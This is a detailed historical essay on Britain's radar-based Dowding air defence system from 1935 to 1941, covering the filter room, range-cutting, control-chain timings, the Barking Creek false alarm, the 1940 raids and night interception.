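The staff at Biggin Hill had one reported position for each bomber, but the chain produced several. Chain Home's bearings were unreliable, so two stations watching the same raid would usually place it in different places, and three stations could make one raid look like three. A controller who believed the reports would send up three squadrons, two of which would find nothing and might be short of fuel when another raid arrived.

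The Air Ministry saw early that somebody would have to combine the reports. Zimmerman's *Information and the Air Defence Revolution, 1917–40* (2007) cites a note dated 24 September 1935 on how to plot information from radar stations, written three months before the government ordered the first five. It traces the wider practice of turning many doubtful reports into one picture to the London defences of the First World War.

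Watson-Watt's team first tried to send plots to Fighter Command with a cathode-ray device. *Radar Personalities* compares it to the absurd machines in Heath Robinson's cartoons, and it was so unreliable that the team soon switched to the telephone. In 1937 Watson-Watt formed a group at Bawdsey to work on reporting. Historic England dates the first filter room to August of that year, when staff began combining Bawdsey's plots with those of two newly opened stations.

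A small team under E. C. Williams then studied how to combine the plots. They had aircraft fly test courses, filtered the plots, and reproduced the resulting tracks on paper to work out how far off each station's bearings were. Their main finding was that the filter room should rely on distances, which were good to about a mile, and largely ignore bearings. If one station reports a raid 50 miles away, the raid lies on a circle of that radius around the station. The distance from a second station gives another circle, and the raid is where the two cross. The RAF called this range-cutting.

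Suppose station B is 30 miles along a straight coast from station A. A reports a raid at 50 miles and B reports it at 45. The raid's distance along the coast from A is

x = (50² − 45² + 30²) / (2 × 30) = 22.9 miles

and its distance out to sea is

y = √(50² − 22.9²) = 44.4 miles

The circles also cross at a second point, the same distance inland, which the operators had normally already ruled out. Nobody in the filter room did this arithmetic, because plotters could find the crossing on the map.

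If A's distance is a mile too long and B's a mile too short, so that they report 51 and 44 miles, the crossing point moves by about 3.2 miles, nearly all of it along the coast. Chain Home's worst bearing error, 12 degrees, would misplace a raid 50 miles away by 10.6 miles. A well-adjusted station with a 2-degree error would misplace it by only 1.7 miles, so range-cutting was not always more accurate than a good bearing. But the filter room rarely knew which bearings were good, and it could trust almost every distance.

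The method became less accurate farther out, where the two circles cross at a narrower angle. For a raid 100 miles from both stations, the same mile of error in each distance could shift the crossing by almost 7 miles. The method was also harder to use with several raids at once. If two stations each report two distances, their circles can cross in four places at sea, and only two of those are the positions of real raids. The filter officer had to rule out the others using the rough bearings, the size of each raid and the earlier plots. This required judgement and could not be reduced to a drill, which is one reason the RAF needed experienced people in the filter room.

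Williams's team also worked out a standard way of reading tracks over the telephone and assessed the operators. The scientists who had designed the screen reported that RAF crews who had watched it for two or three hours a day over six months outperformed them.

In June 1938 the RAF had only an experimental filter room at Bentley Priory, Fighter Command's headquarters at Stanmore, north-west of London. The Air Ministry began moving the operational filter room there from Bawdsey on 29 September, the day before the Munich agreement. The new room took over on 8 November with staff from Bawdsey.

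### One raid, from the coast to the cockpit

An imaginary raid shows how the finished system worked. Twenty-four bombers approach Essex at 200 mph in the summer of 1939, and a station picks them up 80 miles out. One of its crew telephones the bombers' position to the filter room as a map reference.

Plotters in the filter room placed a counter on the map table for each plot. Francis and Crisp (2008), in *Military Command and Control Organisation*, explain that the counter's shape showed which station had sent the plot, and its colour showed when. The clock in each room was divided into five-minute sections coloured red, yellow and blue in turn, and plotters used the colour the minute hand pointed to. A filter officer decided which counters from different stations belonged together and marked the raid's track with arrows. A small label gave the raid's height and number of aircraft. Tellers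 read out the map reference at the tip of each arrow to the operations rooms of Fighter Command, the groups and the sectors.

In Fighter Command's operations room, next to the filter room, staff first had to decide whose aircraft each track showed. Liaison officers from the Navy and from Bomber and Coastal Commands sat there to identify their own. Staff treated any unidentified track within 50 miles of the coast as hostile. They also sent out air-raid warnings, kept the anti-aircraft guns informed and assigned each raid to one of the regional commands, called groups. Essex was in the area of 11 Group, which was based at Uxbridge and defended London and the south-east.

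At Uxbridge the group controller sees the raid as a block on his own map table. Lights on a wall board, called the "tote", show what every squadron is doing. He chooses a squadron and telephones its sector station, the airfield that controls the fighters in that district. The sector controller orders the pilots up, estimates a course to intercept the raid and gives it to their leader by radio.

Each squadron was at one of several levels of notice. A squadron that was "available" had to be able to take off within fifteen minutes, one at "readiness" within five and one at "stand by" within two. At stand by the pilots sat in their cockpits with engines running, which was tiring for the men and bad for the engines, so readiness was the practical compromise.

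The table follows the imaginary raid. The time for a plot to reach the filter room is the RAF's requirement for its telephone lines. The two half-minute delays come from RAF trials of automatic order signals around 1930. The two minutes for filtering are an assumption, since the officer had to wait for at least a second plot to see which way a raid was going. The climb time is the old Hawker Fury's time to 20,000 feet.

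| Step | Minutes | Raid's distance from the coast afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Station's plot reaches the filter room | 1 | 77 miles |
| Filter officer settles the track | 2 | 70 miles |
| Group's order reaches the sector | 0.5 | 68 miles |
| Sector's order reaches the pilots | 0.5 | 67 miles |
| Squadron at readiness leaves the ground | 5 | 50 miles |
| Fighters climb to 20,000 feet | 7.5 | 25 miles |

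The controllers have seven and a half minutes to spare before the bombers cross the coast, minus the time they take to decide. A squadron that was only "available", not at readiness, would have used up more than that. If the station had picked up the raid at 40 miles, the minimum the Air Ministry would accept in 1937, the bombers would have been 15 miles inland before the fighters reached their height. Getting the orders to the pilots takes four minutes, less time than a squadron at readiness needs to take off, so the telephone lines and map rooms were no longer the slowest part of the defence.

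Once fighters were airborne, their sector had to know where they were. Chain Home could not help much, because it faced out to sea and could not reliably tell one side's aircraft from the other's. Sectors instead located fighters by their radio transmissions, a solution Tizard had pointed to in 1936. About once a minute, a device called "pip-squeak" made the flight leader's radio send a steady tone, and three direction-finding stations about 30 miles apart each took a bearing on it. They telephoned the bearings to the sector, where staff plotted them as lines on a map. The fighter was where the lines crossed, or inside the small triangle they formed if they did not quite meet. At 30 miles, a 2-degree error in a bearing misplaced the fighter by only about a mile. A 200 mph fighter flew 3.3 miles in the minute between fixes, but the controller knew its course and could allow for that. Pip-squeak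 was not widely available until early 1940, so many sectors began the war without it.

Controllers gave orders in a short code to save radio time. "Vector" and a number meant a course to steer, "angels 15" a height of 15,000 feet, "buster" full speed, and "pancake" return and land. When the leader saw the bombers, he called "tally ho" and took command, because he could see more than the controller could see on the map. The fighters' radios could reach the ground from about 40 miles away, which limited how far out to sea a sector could direct them. They also suffered from interference. Campbell reports that German and French broadcasting stations deliberately jammed every exercise, though ordinary crowding of the waveband might have sounded much the same.

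When bombers got past the coast, the Observer Corps took over tracking them. Its centres passed the tracks to the group and sector operations rooms, and the group sent them on to Fighter Command. These reports did not go through the filter room, because the centres had already sorted them and sorting them again would only have caused delay. But the observers could see little at night or above cloud.

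Plotters removed the old counters every five minutes so that a table never showed more than two colours and no plot was more than ten minutes old. A raid moved 33 miles in ten minutes, so a controller also had to notice which colour was newer.

The buildings changed more slowly than the procedures. RAF engineers rebuilt the operations room at Hornchurch between 1934 and 1936, with a larger map table tilted about eight degrees towards the controller, and the RAF used the room as the model for its other fighter stations. Early in 1938 the correspondence about the new rooms had gone on so long that Air Commodore Arthur Maund, Fighter Command's head of administration, asked for "some bold Mussolini in the Air Ministry to say 'Do This'". Fighter Command's own underground operations room was not finished until December 1939.

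### The exercises of 1937, 1938 and 1939

The RAF's large air exercise each August was the only time the stations, map rooms and squadrons all had to work at once. These exercises did not produce interception figures as clear as Biggin Hill's, and most of the evidence comes from what the staff changed afterwards and what the commanders wrote.

Radar had begun badly. In one early trial at Bawdsey, Dowding was watching the screen for the attackers when he heard them fly overhead. The trials of April 1937 went much better. Builders had finished two timber towers for the new receiving aerials just in time, and operators could now measure height to within about 2,000 feet.

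In an exercise in August 1937, some eighteen fighter squadrons of 11 Group defended the south-east against about as many bomber squadrons. Francis and Crisp list the targets, which included Tilbury docks, several airfields and the headquarters of both Fighter Command and 11 Group, but they don't say how many interceptions were made. Radar could play only a small part because so few stations were working. Plots from even two or three stations had to be combined, which led to the creation of the filter room at Bawdsey that month.

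A year later, with five stations taking part, the difficulty had moved from the screens to the reporting, because the stations now produced more plots than anyone could use without sorting. Williams's recommendations on range-cutting and telling date from this period, and the filter room moved to Stanmore within weeks after the exercise. By then sector stations had also begun to practise with radar. That June, staff at Biggin Hill were trying out an upright glass map, with numbered rubber suckers stuck to the back to mark the plots.

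The exercise of August 1939 was the first major test of the filter room under RAF control. According to documents that Zimmerman cites, it was scheduled for 8 to 11 August, and Bomber Command's aircraft played the enemy. The report from 11 Group called the radar information "consistently first-rate" and said it had allowed interceptions at the coast. Dowding wrote that "daylight raids were normally tracked and intercepted with ease and regularity". That statement includes no interception rate, and with war three weeks away he had reason to want good news. But he was sparing with praise, and the scientists at Bawdsey were writing their own report on the same exercise.

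He had limited his verdict to daylight. At Biggin Hill the RAF had put off most of the work on night interception because it was harder and airborne radar was not ready. The staff also could not reliably tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Bawdsey had the beginnings of a solution in 1937, but few aircraft carried a recognition set by September 1939, and RAF fighters attacked each other in the first week of the war.

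### How the scientists' studies became operational research

Scientists had helped the armed forces before, usually by inventing or improving equipment, but Williams's team studied how people used existing equipment. Zimmerman lists an April 1938 paper in which Edmund Dixon, a Bawdsey scientist, proposed a "tactical analysis" of large air defence operations. According to the Air Ministry history, the phrase "operational research" dates from that summer's exercise, and Rowe, by then in charge at Bawdsey, probably coined it. The history treats the work at Biggin Hill and in the filter room as the earliest example, although the Admiralty had consulted scientists, including Lord Rutherford, about fighting submarines in the First World War.

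Rowe sent another group, G. A. Roberts, I. H. Cole and J. Woodforde, to watch the controllers in the group operations rooms. Roberts, a communications engineer, found that he could not improve the telephone system without studying what each officer did with the information, so he examined the whole chain of command from the filter room down to the sector. Woodforde worked on the rooms' equipment, and Cole on the last few minutes of an interception. The RAF adopted most of the group's recommendations at once.

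The teams' position was still informal. Rowe's research station was to move to Dundee if war came, and he and Squadron Leader Hart, who ran the radar stations, privately agreed to leave a few scientists in the south. Williams's team went to Stanmore for the 1939 exercise, and Dowding was so pleased with its help that he asked for a permanent section. Air Commodore Keith Park, Dowding's senior staff officer, pressed Bawdsey to release Roberts's team too. By the outbreak of war both teams were at Fighter Command under Harold Larnder.

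Putting civilians in an operational headquarters was unusual, and the Air Ministry history gives three reasons for it. Apart from two or three RAF officers, only the Bawdsey scientists understood radar. The RAF's own technical officers cared more about the equipment than about how it changed the fighting. And the scientists could tell Bawdsey what the next radar sets should do. Perhaps the most important condition was that Dowding let them look at everything and took their advice, since a study of procedure is useless unless someone with authority will change it. By September 1941 Coastal and Bomber Commands had sections of their own.

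The RAF spent most of its money on bombers, but its scientific effort after 1935 went mostly into fighter interception, and Bomber Command was late to get its own team of scientists. Kirby and Capey (1997), in *The air defence of Great Britain, 1920–1940*, ask why the RAF's scientific work neglected its bombers. Tizard chaired a committee on air offence from 1937, with much the same members as the one on defence, but no team of scientists worked alongside bomber crews to measure how many of them found their targets.

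### Who built the system

The system is named after Dowding, and most histories give him the credit for it. In a lecture printed in the RAF Museum's *The Battle Re-Thought*, the historian Derek Wood says that a lesser man would have been overwhelmed by the task. Campbell argues that this account leaves out other officers, above all her father, Sholto Douglas. In 1936 Douglas was the Air Ministry's Director of Staff Duties, responsible for training and large exercises, and he later succeeded Dowding at Fighter Command.

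The letters she prints show that Douglas acted quickly. On 14 July 1936, the day after Tizard saw Courtney, he wrote to the commander of 11 Group, Philip Joubert de la Ferté, to ask for aircraft and ground facilities, saying the ministry was "very anxious to do all we can to help Mr Tizard". The two men chose Biggin Hill. The trials began three weeks later, and Douglas authorised them to go on for as long as necessary. When Dowding proposed in November 1937 to move them to Northolt, Douglas and his colleague Robert Saundby kept them at Biggin Hill, which had new equipment and could work with the radar station at Dunkirk in Kent.

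These letters also show that the Air Ministry officers who had to approve the trials did so in a day. This corrects the usual story, repeated by Bournemouth University, that Tizard began the trials against strong resistance from senior military figures, though some of them may have complained.

Campbell goes further and calls Douglas responsible for instigating the trials, but her own evidence does not support that. Tizard had the idea, Courtney approved it and Douglas carried it out. Her description of Dowding as difficult is better supported. He complained in July 1936 that the ministry had told him too little about the trials, and in December 1937 that he had learned of a new programme by chance. Saundby replied that everything had followed an agreement Dowding himself had made that April. But she also quotes an anonymous 1940 memorandum that called Fighter Command a one-man show, which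 was written by people who wanted Dowding out.

Several parts of the system clearly came from others. Ashmore had built the London defences around a central map room by 1918, and Dowding inherited the Observer Corps, the sectors and the coloured clock. Tizard and Grenfell's staff worked out how to steer the fighters. Watson-Watt set up the group that invented the filter room, and Williams and his colleagues made it reliable. Campbell quotes the RAF's signals history, which attributes the trials' success partly to their freedom from interference by higher authority. This weakens Douglas's claim to credit as much as Dowding's.

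Dowding joined these pieces and insisted on how they worked together. He had funded the first radar experiments in 1935. As commander, he had every radar report sent to one filter room, so that the whole country used the same track for the same raid. He left the groups to choose squadrons and the sectors to steer them. This division meant that pilots heard only what they needed, and it depended on the commander not directing squadrons himself. Douglas might have run the system well, but there is little sign that he designed it.

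Critics in the RAF and the Air Ministry had warned that a single filter room could be overwhelmed or bombed, but Dowding had resisted dividing it. Douglas's official despatch, published in The Gazette, records that Fighter Command split it up among the groups at the end of 1940, soon after he took over.

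## How the system performed in war, 1939–1941

Three days after Britain declared war, RAF fighters shot down two of their own aircraft over East Anglia and killed one of the pilots. A fault at a radar station had contributed to the false alarm that sent the fighters up. The RAF came to call the incident the Battle of Barking Creek, though the creek is in east London, far from the fight.

### The false alarm of 6 September 1939

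*The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) reconstructs the morning from the squadrons' records. At about 6.15 a searchlight crew on Mersea Island, in Essex, heard an aircraft above thick fog. Dowding said in 1954 that it had been a Dutch civil aircraft. At 6.30 the fighter group for the south-east, 11 Group, sent up twelve Hurricanes of 151 Squadron from North Weald to investigate.

These Hurricanes then appeared on the screen at the Chain Home station at Canewdon, near Southend. The equipment that should have suppressed signals from inland had failed, so aircraft behind the station appeared to be in front of it. North Weald is about 25 miles west of Canewdon, so the operators saw a formation about 25 miles to the east, over the sea. The RAF sent more fighters to meet it, and each new squadron looked like another wave of raiders. By the end, 116 aircraft were in the air.

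Twelve Spitfires of 74 Squadron were among them. Their leader, Flight Lieutenant Adolf Malan, saw aircraft ahead and ordered an attack. Two of his pilots, John Freeborn and Vincent Byrne, fired on a pair of Hurricanes flying some way behind the rest of 56 Squadron. Freeborn killed Pilot Officer Montagu Hulton-Harrop, and Byrne's target, Pilot Officer Frank Rose, crash-landed near Ipswich. Many accounts say that Rose and Hulton-Harrop had taken off without orders. In a statement released in 2014, Rose said that his squadron commander had ordered him to his aircraft.

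A court martial acquitted Freeborn and Byrne in October. Malan testified that he had cancelled the attack by radio, but nobody else in the squadron had heard him. Black suggests that his order was blocked by pip-squeak, a device that made a fighter's radio send a signal for direction-finding stations. Pip-squeak took over the radio for fourteen seconds in every minute, so it would have interrupted a two-second order about one time in four. The device was also scarce in 1939, and Malan's aircraft may not have carried one. Black's explanation is possible but not the most likely.

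Squadron Leader Edward Donaldson, who led 151 Squadron, blamed the controllers. The controllers had sent up far too many fighters for one unidentified aircraft, but their maps showed a growing raid. The fog also kept ground observers from seeing whose aircraft they were. Engineers had supposedly cured the fault at Canewdon earlier in 1939, but they took another week to find it.

### Repairs in the quiet months

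Until the summer of 1940 the Luftwaffe sent only small formations against Britain, mostly to attack ships or lay mines. The RAF used these months to find faults in its system. After a raid on the Firth of Forth in October 1939, scientists at Fighter Command studied almost every daylight raid that the fighters had failed to intercept, according to the Air Ministry's history of operational research.

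The hardest problem was telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones. The RAF's recognition set had to answer stations on several wavelengths, so it swept through each band every six or twelve seconds, and a station saw the reply only when the sweep passed its own wavelength. Not all RAF aircraft had the set when the Battle of Britain began. In July 1941 scientists found that 73 per cent of friendly aircraft showed a response on Chain Home screens, a figure that was almost certainly too high, according to the Air Ministry's history. Even at that rate, a controller who treated every silent aircraft as German would have misidentified about a quarter of the RAF's own.

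The new Chain Home Low stations, which began to open at the end of 1939, measured direction much better than Chain Home but for months gave erratic distances. The older stations had the opposite faults, so staff in the filter room had to learn which station to trust for which measurement.

Staffing caused some of the trouble. The first men to filter the plots were non-commissioned wireless operators, who lacked the authority to correct a station or a plotter. Early in 1940 the scientists persuaded Fighter Command to use officers instead. The selection centre had little idea what qualities the work needed and decided that stockbrokers would have them. According to the history, the officers it chose were of high calibre, but not the right calibre for the work. Later the scientists and the Cambridge Psychological Laboratory devised selection tests.

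The scientists also persuaded Fighter Command to let each station shut down for an hour's maintenance every day. Neighbouring stations could watch more carefully during a planned shutdown, whereas a breakdown could come during a raid.

The RAF was slowest to extend the system westward. In January 1940 continuous cover ended at Tangmere in Sussex, because planners had expected bombers to come from Germany. Dowding's official despatch, *The Battle of Britain* (1946), records that he asked for an extension on 2 and 4 February and received approval on 8 May. By the end of June the Germans held the French coast opposite the uncovered counties. Only one fighter squadron was based west of Middle Wallop in Hampshire at the start of June, but two months later there were seven, with radar stations, observers and a filter room at Plymouth to direct them.

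### Warning times and errors in 1940

Dowding put the average effective range of Chain Home at about 80 miles, and nearly 200 in the best conditions. A range of 80 miles gave 24 minutes' warning of a 200 mph bomber, twice what the Air Ministry had been willing to accept in 1937. Chain Home Low, which covered aircraft flying too low for the main chain, had a range of about 30 miles, or nine minutes' warning at the same speed.

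A bomber could cross the narrowest part of the Channel in little more than six minutes, but controllers could usually see a raid forming before it set out, because large formations first had to climb and meet their escorts over the Pas de Calais, well within radar range. Controllers had to decide how many squadrons to send up and how many to keep back without knowing where the raid was going or which formations carried bombs.

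Height was the least accurate measurement, and many stations had not yet properly corrected their readings for the ground in front of them. Stations often gave different heights for the same aircraft, and sometimes one reported a definite height for an aircraft flying too low for it to measure. In one early raid on Lincolnshire, at least one reading put a Dornier bomber at 5,000 feet. A scientist in the filter room judged it to be at 18,000 feet, and the fighters found it there.

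Estimates of aircraft numbers never became reliable. The scientists could give filter officers only simple rules, such as taking the higher figure when one station reported one aircraft and another reported three. That rule protected the fighters from surprise, but it also encouraged controllers to send too many of them.

During the mass raids of late summer, the system's operators and plotters sometimes reached the limit of what they could handle. Fighter Command's scientists tested each group of workers to find the slowest, then recommended a simpler way to report heavy traffic and an officer at each station to supervise its reports. They also asked designers to consider the comfort of people who had to watch a screen for hours. Dunkirk, in Kent, was the first station to try the new arrangement, but only later in the year, after the heaviest daylight fighting, so the RAF won the battle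 without these improvements.

### The bombing of the radar stations

On 12 August German aircraft bombed four Chain Home stations on the south coast. The table also includes two later raids.

| Station | Bombed | Time out of action |
|---|---|---|
| Dover | 12 August | A few hours |
| Rye | 12 August | A few hours |
| Pevensey | 12 August | A few hours |
| Ventnor, Isle of Wight | 12 and 16 August | About eleven days |
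| Poling, Sussex | 18 August | Most of the rest of August |

The bombs at Ventnor damaged or destroyed most of the buildings but injured only one soldier. A mobile radar set filled in until the station was repaired, and another filled in for Poling. Bombers seldom brought down the steel lattice towers, because the blast passed through them.

The spacing of the stations also protected the chain. Dowding gives an average of about 30 miles between them. Suppose the coast is straight and every station sees 80 miles. If one fails, its neighbours can still see a raid directly in front of it at

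√(80² − 30²) ≈ 74 miles

so the loss costs only 6 miles of range, or less than two minutes of warning. The neighbours lose sight of the raid again about 25 miles out, where it leaves the 100-degree arc that each of them watches, but by then the fighters should be on their way.

Losing three neighbouring stations is far more serious. The nearest working stations are 60 miles to either side of the middle of the gap. They can first detect a raid approaching that point when it is 53 miles away, and they lose it about a minute later, at 50 miles, when it leaves their arcs of coverage. Dover, Rye and Pevensey were neighbours, so on the morning of 12 August the Luftwaffe had picked nearly the right targets. The actual coast bends, and other stations in Kent overlooked part of the gap, but repeated raids on those three stations would have done more harm than single raids on twice as many.

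On 15 August the Luftwaffe's commander, Hermann Göring, doubted that there was any point in continuing to attack the radar stations, since none of those attacked had gone out of action, according to a remark quoted by the RAF Museum. In fact, Ventnor had. The Luftwaffe raided the stations again on 16 and 18 August but made no sustained effort after that. Its dive-bombers, which were its best weapon against small targets, suffered such heavy losses on the 18th that it withdrew them from the battle.

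*Chain Home (AMES Type 1) Radar Stations*, a page on a website about the battle, argues that German intelligence knew of the stations but did not understand how much the defence depended on them. A few Luftwaffe signals officers understood this, but nobody acted on their advice for long. German crews could see that the towers were still standing, but not the filter room or how quickly a report from the towers put a squadron in their path. The Luftwaffe concentrated on airfields from mid-August until 7 September, then turned to London.

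### The raids of 15 August and 15 September

On 15 August the Luftwaffe also attacked the north-east of England, hoping to find it undefended while the fighters were busy in the south. About sixty-five Heinkel bombers and some thirty-five long-range fighters set out across the North Sea from Norway. Radar detected them more than 90 miles out, which gave about 27 minutes' warning. The operators first estimated twenty aircraft and later thirty, but the Spitfire pilots who met them near the Farne Islands found about a hundred.

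The warning was still long enough for several squadrons to join in, including the Blenheims of 219 Squadron, which Weapons and Warfare mentions among the defenders. A second force from Denmark bombed an airfield in Yorkshire. The Luftwaffe lost about one in seven of the aircraft it sent against the north that day, without shooting down a British fighter, and never tried another large daylight raid there. *Radar Saves The Day*, in Invention & Technology, ranks the day's fighting among the most decisive of the battle. Radar contributed more in the north than in the south because the single-engined Messerschmitt 109 could not fly that far, so fighters that arrived in time met weakly escorted bombers.

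The most complete interception figures are for 15 September, when the Luftwaffe made two large attacks on London. The historian Alfred Price analysed them in an address printed in the Royal Air Force Historical Society's *Journal 29* (2003).

| | Around noon | Afternoon |
|---|---|---|
| German bombers | 25 | 114 |
| RAF squadrons sent up | 23 | 28 |
| Squadrons that made contact | 22 | 28 |
| German bombers lost | 6 | 21 |
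| German fighters lost | 9 | 12 |
| RAF fighters lost | 13 | 15 |

Fifty of fifty-one squadrons found the enemy, a remarkably high rate. The RAF had intercepted half of all raids in its 1927 exercise, but the two rates aren't directly comparable because one counts squadrons and the other counts raids.

Two circumstances made the system look better that day than it otherwise would have. The four previous big daylight raids had all gone to London, so Air Vice-Marshal Keith Park, who commanded 11 Group, could guess the target. The bombers also flew into a wind of about 90 mph. Price says the surviving Dorniers went home three times as fast as they had come, which implies an airspeed of 180 mph and a ground speed of only 90 mph on the way in. At that speed, the 60 miles from Dungeness to London took forty minutes instead of twenty. Price estimates that the delay gave the defenders about fifteen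 extra minutes. It also left the noon bombers without most of their escort, which ran low on fuel and turned back.

The stations could not distinguish bombers from fighters, which let one attack through at noon. Twenty-one Messerschmitt 109s carrying bombs flew to London above 20,000 feet, where RAF pilots took them for an ordinary fighter sweep and left them alone. The German aircraft hit railway targets and returned without loss.

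The main bomber formations all reached London, as Baldwin had predicted bombers would, though cloud and fighters spoiled much of their bombing. But the Luftwaffe lost 27 of its 139 bombers, or 19 per cent, and a force losing bombers at that rate would be down to about a third of its strength after five attacks.

The fighters claimed 185 aircraft that day but destroyed 56. Nine pilots claimed the same Dornier, which fell by Victoria Station. The Luftwaffe lost aircraft on about 5.5 per cent of its sorties, and Fighter Command on 5.3 per cent of those it flew against the London raids. Price gives a total of 1,110 German sorties, but his own figures add up to about 1,010, the total used for the percentage here. Good warning let the RAF meet the Luftwaffe on nearly equal terms, but its fighters then had to shoot the German aircraft down with light machine guns, and one Dornier got home with more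 than 200 bullet holes.

Price thinks the greatest effect was on German morale. Intelligence officers had told the crews that Fighter Command was almost finished, but over London the crews met more than fifty fighters in one formation, the "Big Wing" of five squadrons from the neighbouring 12 Group under Squadron Leader Douglas Bader. The Wing claimed to have shot down 52 aircraft that day, of which Price can confirm five, plus two shared with other squadrons. Two days later Hitler postponed the invasion.

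### Did radar treble Fighter Command's strength?

Popular accounts sometimes say that radar multiplied the strength of Fighter Command by about three, but they rarely show a calculation. The figure looks more like a rule of thumb than a measurement. It most likely comes from the number of squadrons needed for standing patrols, which the RAF Museum says radar made unnecessary. Keeping one squadron in the air took about three squadrons, so a force that could wait on the ground until it knew a raid was coming could send about three times as many.

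On 15 September the RAF sent up 28 squadrons to meet the afternoon raid. If the same squadrons had flown patrols instead, they could have kept nine or ten in the air at a time, so radar's advantage was about threefold, assuming every patrol was in the right place. But nine squadrons spread from Suffolk to Hampshire might have had only two or three near the raid, which would have made the advantage about tenfold.

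Without radar, the Observer Corps could still have reported raids as they crossed the coast, so patrols were not the only alternative. By the timings worked out earlier for the control system, a squadron at readiness needed about fourteen and a half minutes to receive an order, take off and reach 20,000 feet, not counting the time for filtering radar plots. A 200 mph bomber took eighteen minutes to fly from Dungeness to London. Squadrons near London could have met such a raid at the edge of the city, but hardly over Kent, and those from 12 Group would usually have arrived late. On 15 September, when the bombers flew against a headwind, observers would have given London's fighters plenty of time.

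The multiplier depended on the target. For a port or a convoy on the south coast, observers gave almost no warning, so the alternative to radar was to keep fighters on patrol. For London on a windy day, radar added much less. At night, as the winter showed, it added very little. A multiplier of three is a fair estimate of the flying that radar saved by day, but it is too precise for any other use.

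### How much did radar matter?

Dowding, who led Fighter Command during the Battle of Britain, called radar's warnings "a vital factor" that no other means could have supplied. His successor, Sholto Douglas, said that without the radar chain the battle "might never have been won". *How Britain was saved by radar*, a Physics World review of Louis Brown's history of wartime radar, says the book makes it clear that Britain would have lost without radar.

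The historian Anthony Cumming argues that radar's part in the battle has been exaggerated, and that the Royal Navy did more than Fighter Command to deter an invasion. Considerable evidence from 1940 supports the first claim. Radar gave inaccurate heights and numbers, missed low aircraft and could not follow raids inland. Dowding wrote that without the Observer Corps the RAF would rarely have intercepted anything over land. His despatch also attributes survival partly to the Cabinet's decision in May to send no more fighters to France and to the rise in aircraft production under Lord Beaverbrook. The National WWII Museum's *The Battle of Britain* adds a third reason, the increase in the RAF's output of trained fighter pilots that summer from 39 to about 115 a fortnight.

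Most of these points show that radar was not sufficient, which its defenders seldom deny, but not that Britain could have managed without it. More pilots and aircraft would have helped less if two-thirds of them had been flying patrols or refuelling. The Observer Corps could guide fighters over Kent only if they were already airborne, and they had usually taken off on a radar warning. Errors in height led to deaths, but a squadron a few thousand feet too low still had a chance to fight, unlike one on the ground.

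The sceptics have a better case against radar alone. The same review compares Britain with Pearl Harbor, where the Americans had adequate radar in December 1941 but no effective plan for using it. The RAF today calls the Dowding system as a whole "critical" to victory, which is easier to defend than any claim for the stations by themselves. Cumming's point about the Navy concerns the threat of invasion. Even if the Luftwaffe had beaten Fighter Command, German barges would still have had to cross a sea defended by British destroyers. Radar helped to win the air battle, but whether losing that battle would have led to an invasion depends mainly on the Navy.

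Göring's choice of targets also mattered, and the RAF Museum asks whether radar won the battle or his failure to appreciate it did. The chain needed both its own resilience and his impatience, but its resilience made him more likely to lose patience, since three of the four stations bombed on 12 August were working again that day.

### Why the system failed at night

On 7 September 1940 the Luftwaffe began bombing London by night as well as by day, and by the end of October it had given up large daylight raids. Chain Home detected night bombers just as well as day bombers, but the defence broke down once the night bombers had crossed the coast.

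By day, a controller usually needed only to bring a squadron within three miles of the bombers, because its pilots could then see them. On a dark night, a pilot might not see a bomber until it was a few hundred yards away. The Observer Corps had to follow night raids by sound, and Dowding judged its plots inadequate for accurate interception. The searchlights also relied on sound locators, which could seldom cope with the speed of modern bombers, according to Douglas's despatch in The London Gazette (1948). Cloud and haze often hid the target as well. Grouping the lights in threes made them brighter but left wider gaps, and in September 1941 the Army separated them again.

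Bawdsey's scientists had been working on airborne interception radar since before the war to solve this problem. The set in service in 1940 had a range of two or three miles at best. Its range was also never greater than the fighter's height, because the echo from the ground swamped the fainter echo of any aircraft farther away than the ground.

| Fighter's height | Greatest possible range |
|---|---|
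| 15,000 feet | 2.8 miles |
| 10,000 feet | 1.9 miles |
| 5,000 feet | 0.9 miles |

Low-flying minelayers were therefore almost safe from it. Ground controllers had to bring the fighter within a mile or two of the bomber, at about the right height and on roughly the same course, before the fighter's radar was useful. Staff in the sector rooms located the fighter from its radio signals and the bomber from observers' reports, so the errors in the two positions added together.

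In late July 1940, a Blenheim of the Fighter Interception Unit, which tested airborne radar, shot down a Dornier near Brighton in the first success for the equipment. The RAF Museum dates the first airborne radar kill to 19 November, by 604 Squadron. Both dates can be right if the museum means the first kill by an ordinary squadron. The Blenheim was too slow to catch most bombers, and the faster Beaufighter was only beginning to arrive in the autumn.

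The guns helped morale more than they hindered the bombers. In September General Frederick Pile of Anti-Aircraft Command roughly doubled the defences south of London within 24 hours, and the noise delighted Londoners. Dowding claimed that on some nights 60 per cent of the raiders approaching from the south turned back and dropped their bombs outside the main barrage. His evidence was the tracks on the operations tables, which at night came largely from sound plots that he distrusted. The tracks could show roughly where a raid had turned, but the percentage may be unreliable.

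On the night of 14 November about 450 bombers attacked Coventry in bright moonlight. Aircraft that followed radio beams lit fires in the city for the rest to aim at. British engineers could jam or mislead some German navigation signals, but their jamming failed against these beams that night. The bombers destroyed much of the city centre and killed more than 550 people. Fighter Command flew over a hundred sorties without shooting down any bombers, and anti-aircraft gunners brought down at most one, about 0.2 per cent of the force. The daylight bombers over London on 15 September had lost nearly a hundred times that share.

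### Ground-controlled interception, 1940–1941

In August 1940 Harold Larnder, who led Fighter Command's scientists, explained that neither kind of coastal station could direct a night fighter because the displays were unsuitable, there were gaps in coverage at some heights, and the stations were already busy reporting raids. He proposed modifying a Chain Home Low set. Its successor, the ground-controlled interception station, had a rotating aerial, a way of measuring height and a new display called the plan position indicator, a round screen that showed aircraft as if on a map.

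The controller could see the bomber and the fighter on the same screen and needed only their positions relative to each other, so an error that moved both by the same amount did not matter. A recognition set in the fighter let him tell the two apart.

Six of these stations were working by the end of 1940. Each could direct one interception at a time, or three or four an hour, while bombers often entered its area at fifteen an hour. About forty bombers an hour had flown over Coventry for eleven hours, so a single station could have tried to intercept fewer than one in ten. Later stations had two controllers, each handling two interceptions.

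Night defence also affected the argument over the filter room. *If the RAF had been defeated in the Battle of Britain*, a discussion on an aviation forum, quotes an account in which a committee under Sir John Salmond recommended moving filtering to the groups to save time. Dowding complained that the question had been "disinterred" and repeated his objections. Fighter Command's scientists had independently recommended the same move. Douglas made the change, though the telephone lines delayed its completion until September 1941.

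Night fighters claimed the following numbers of German aircraft in the first five months of 1941.

| Month, 1941 | Aircraft claimed by night fighters |
|---|---|
| January | 3 |
| February | 4 |
| March | 22 |
| April | 48 |
| May | 96 |

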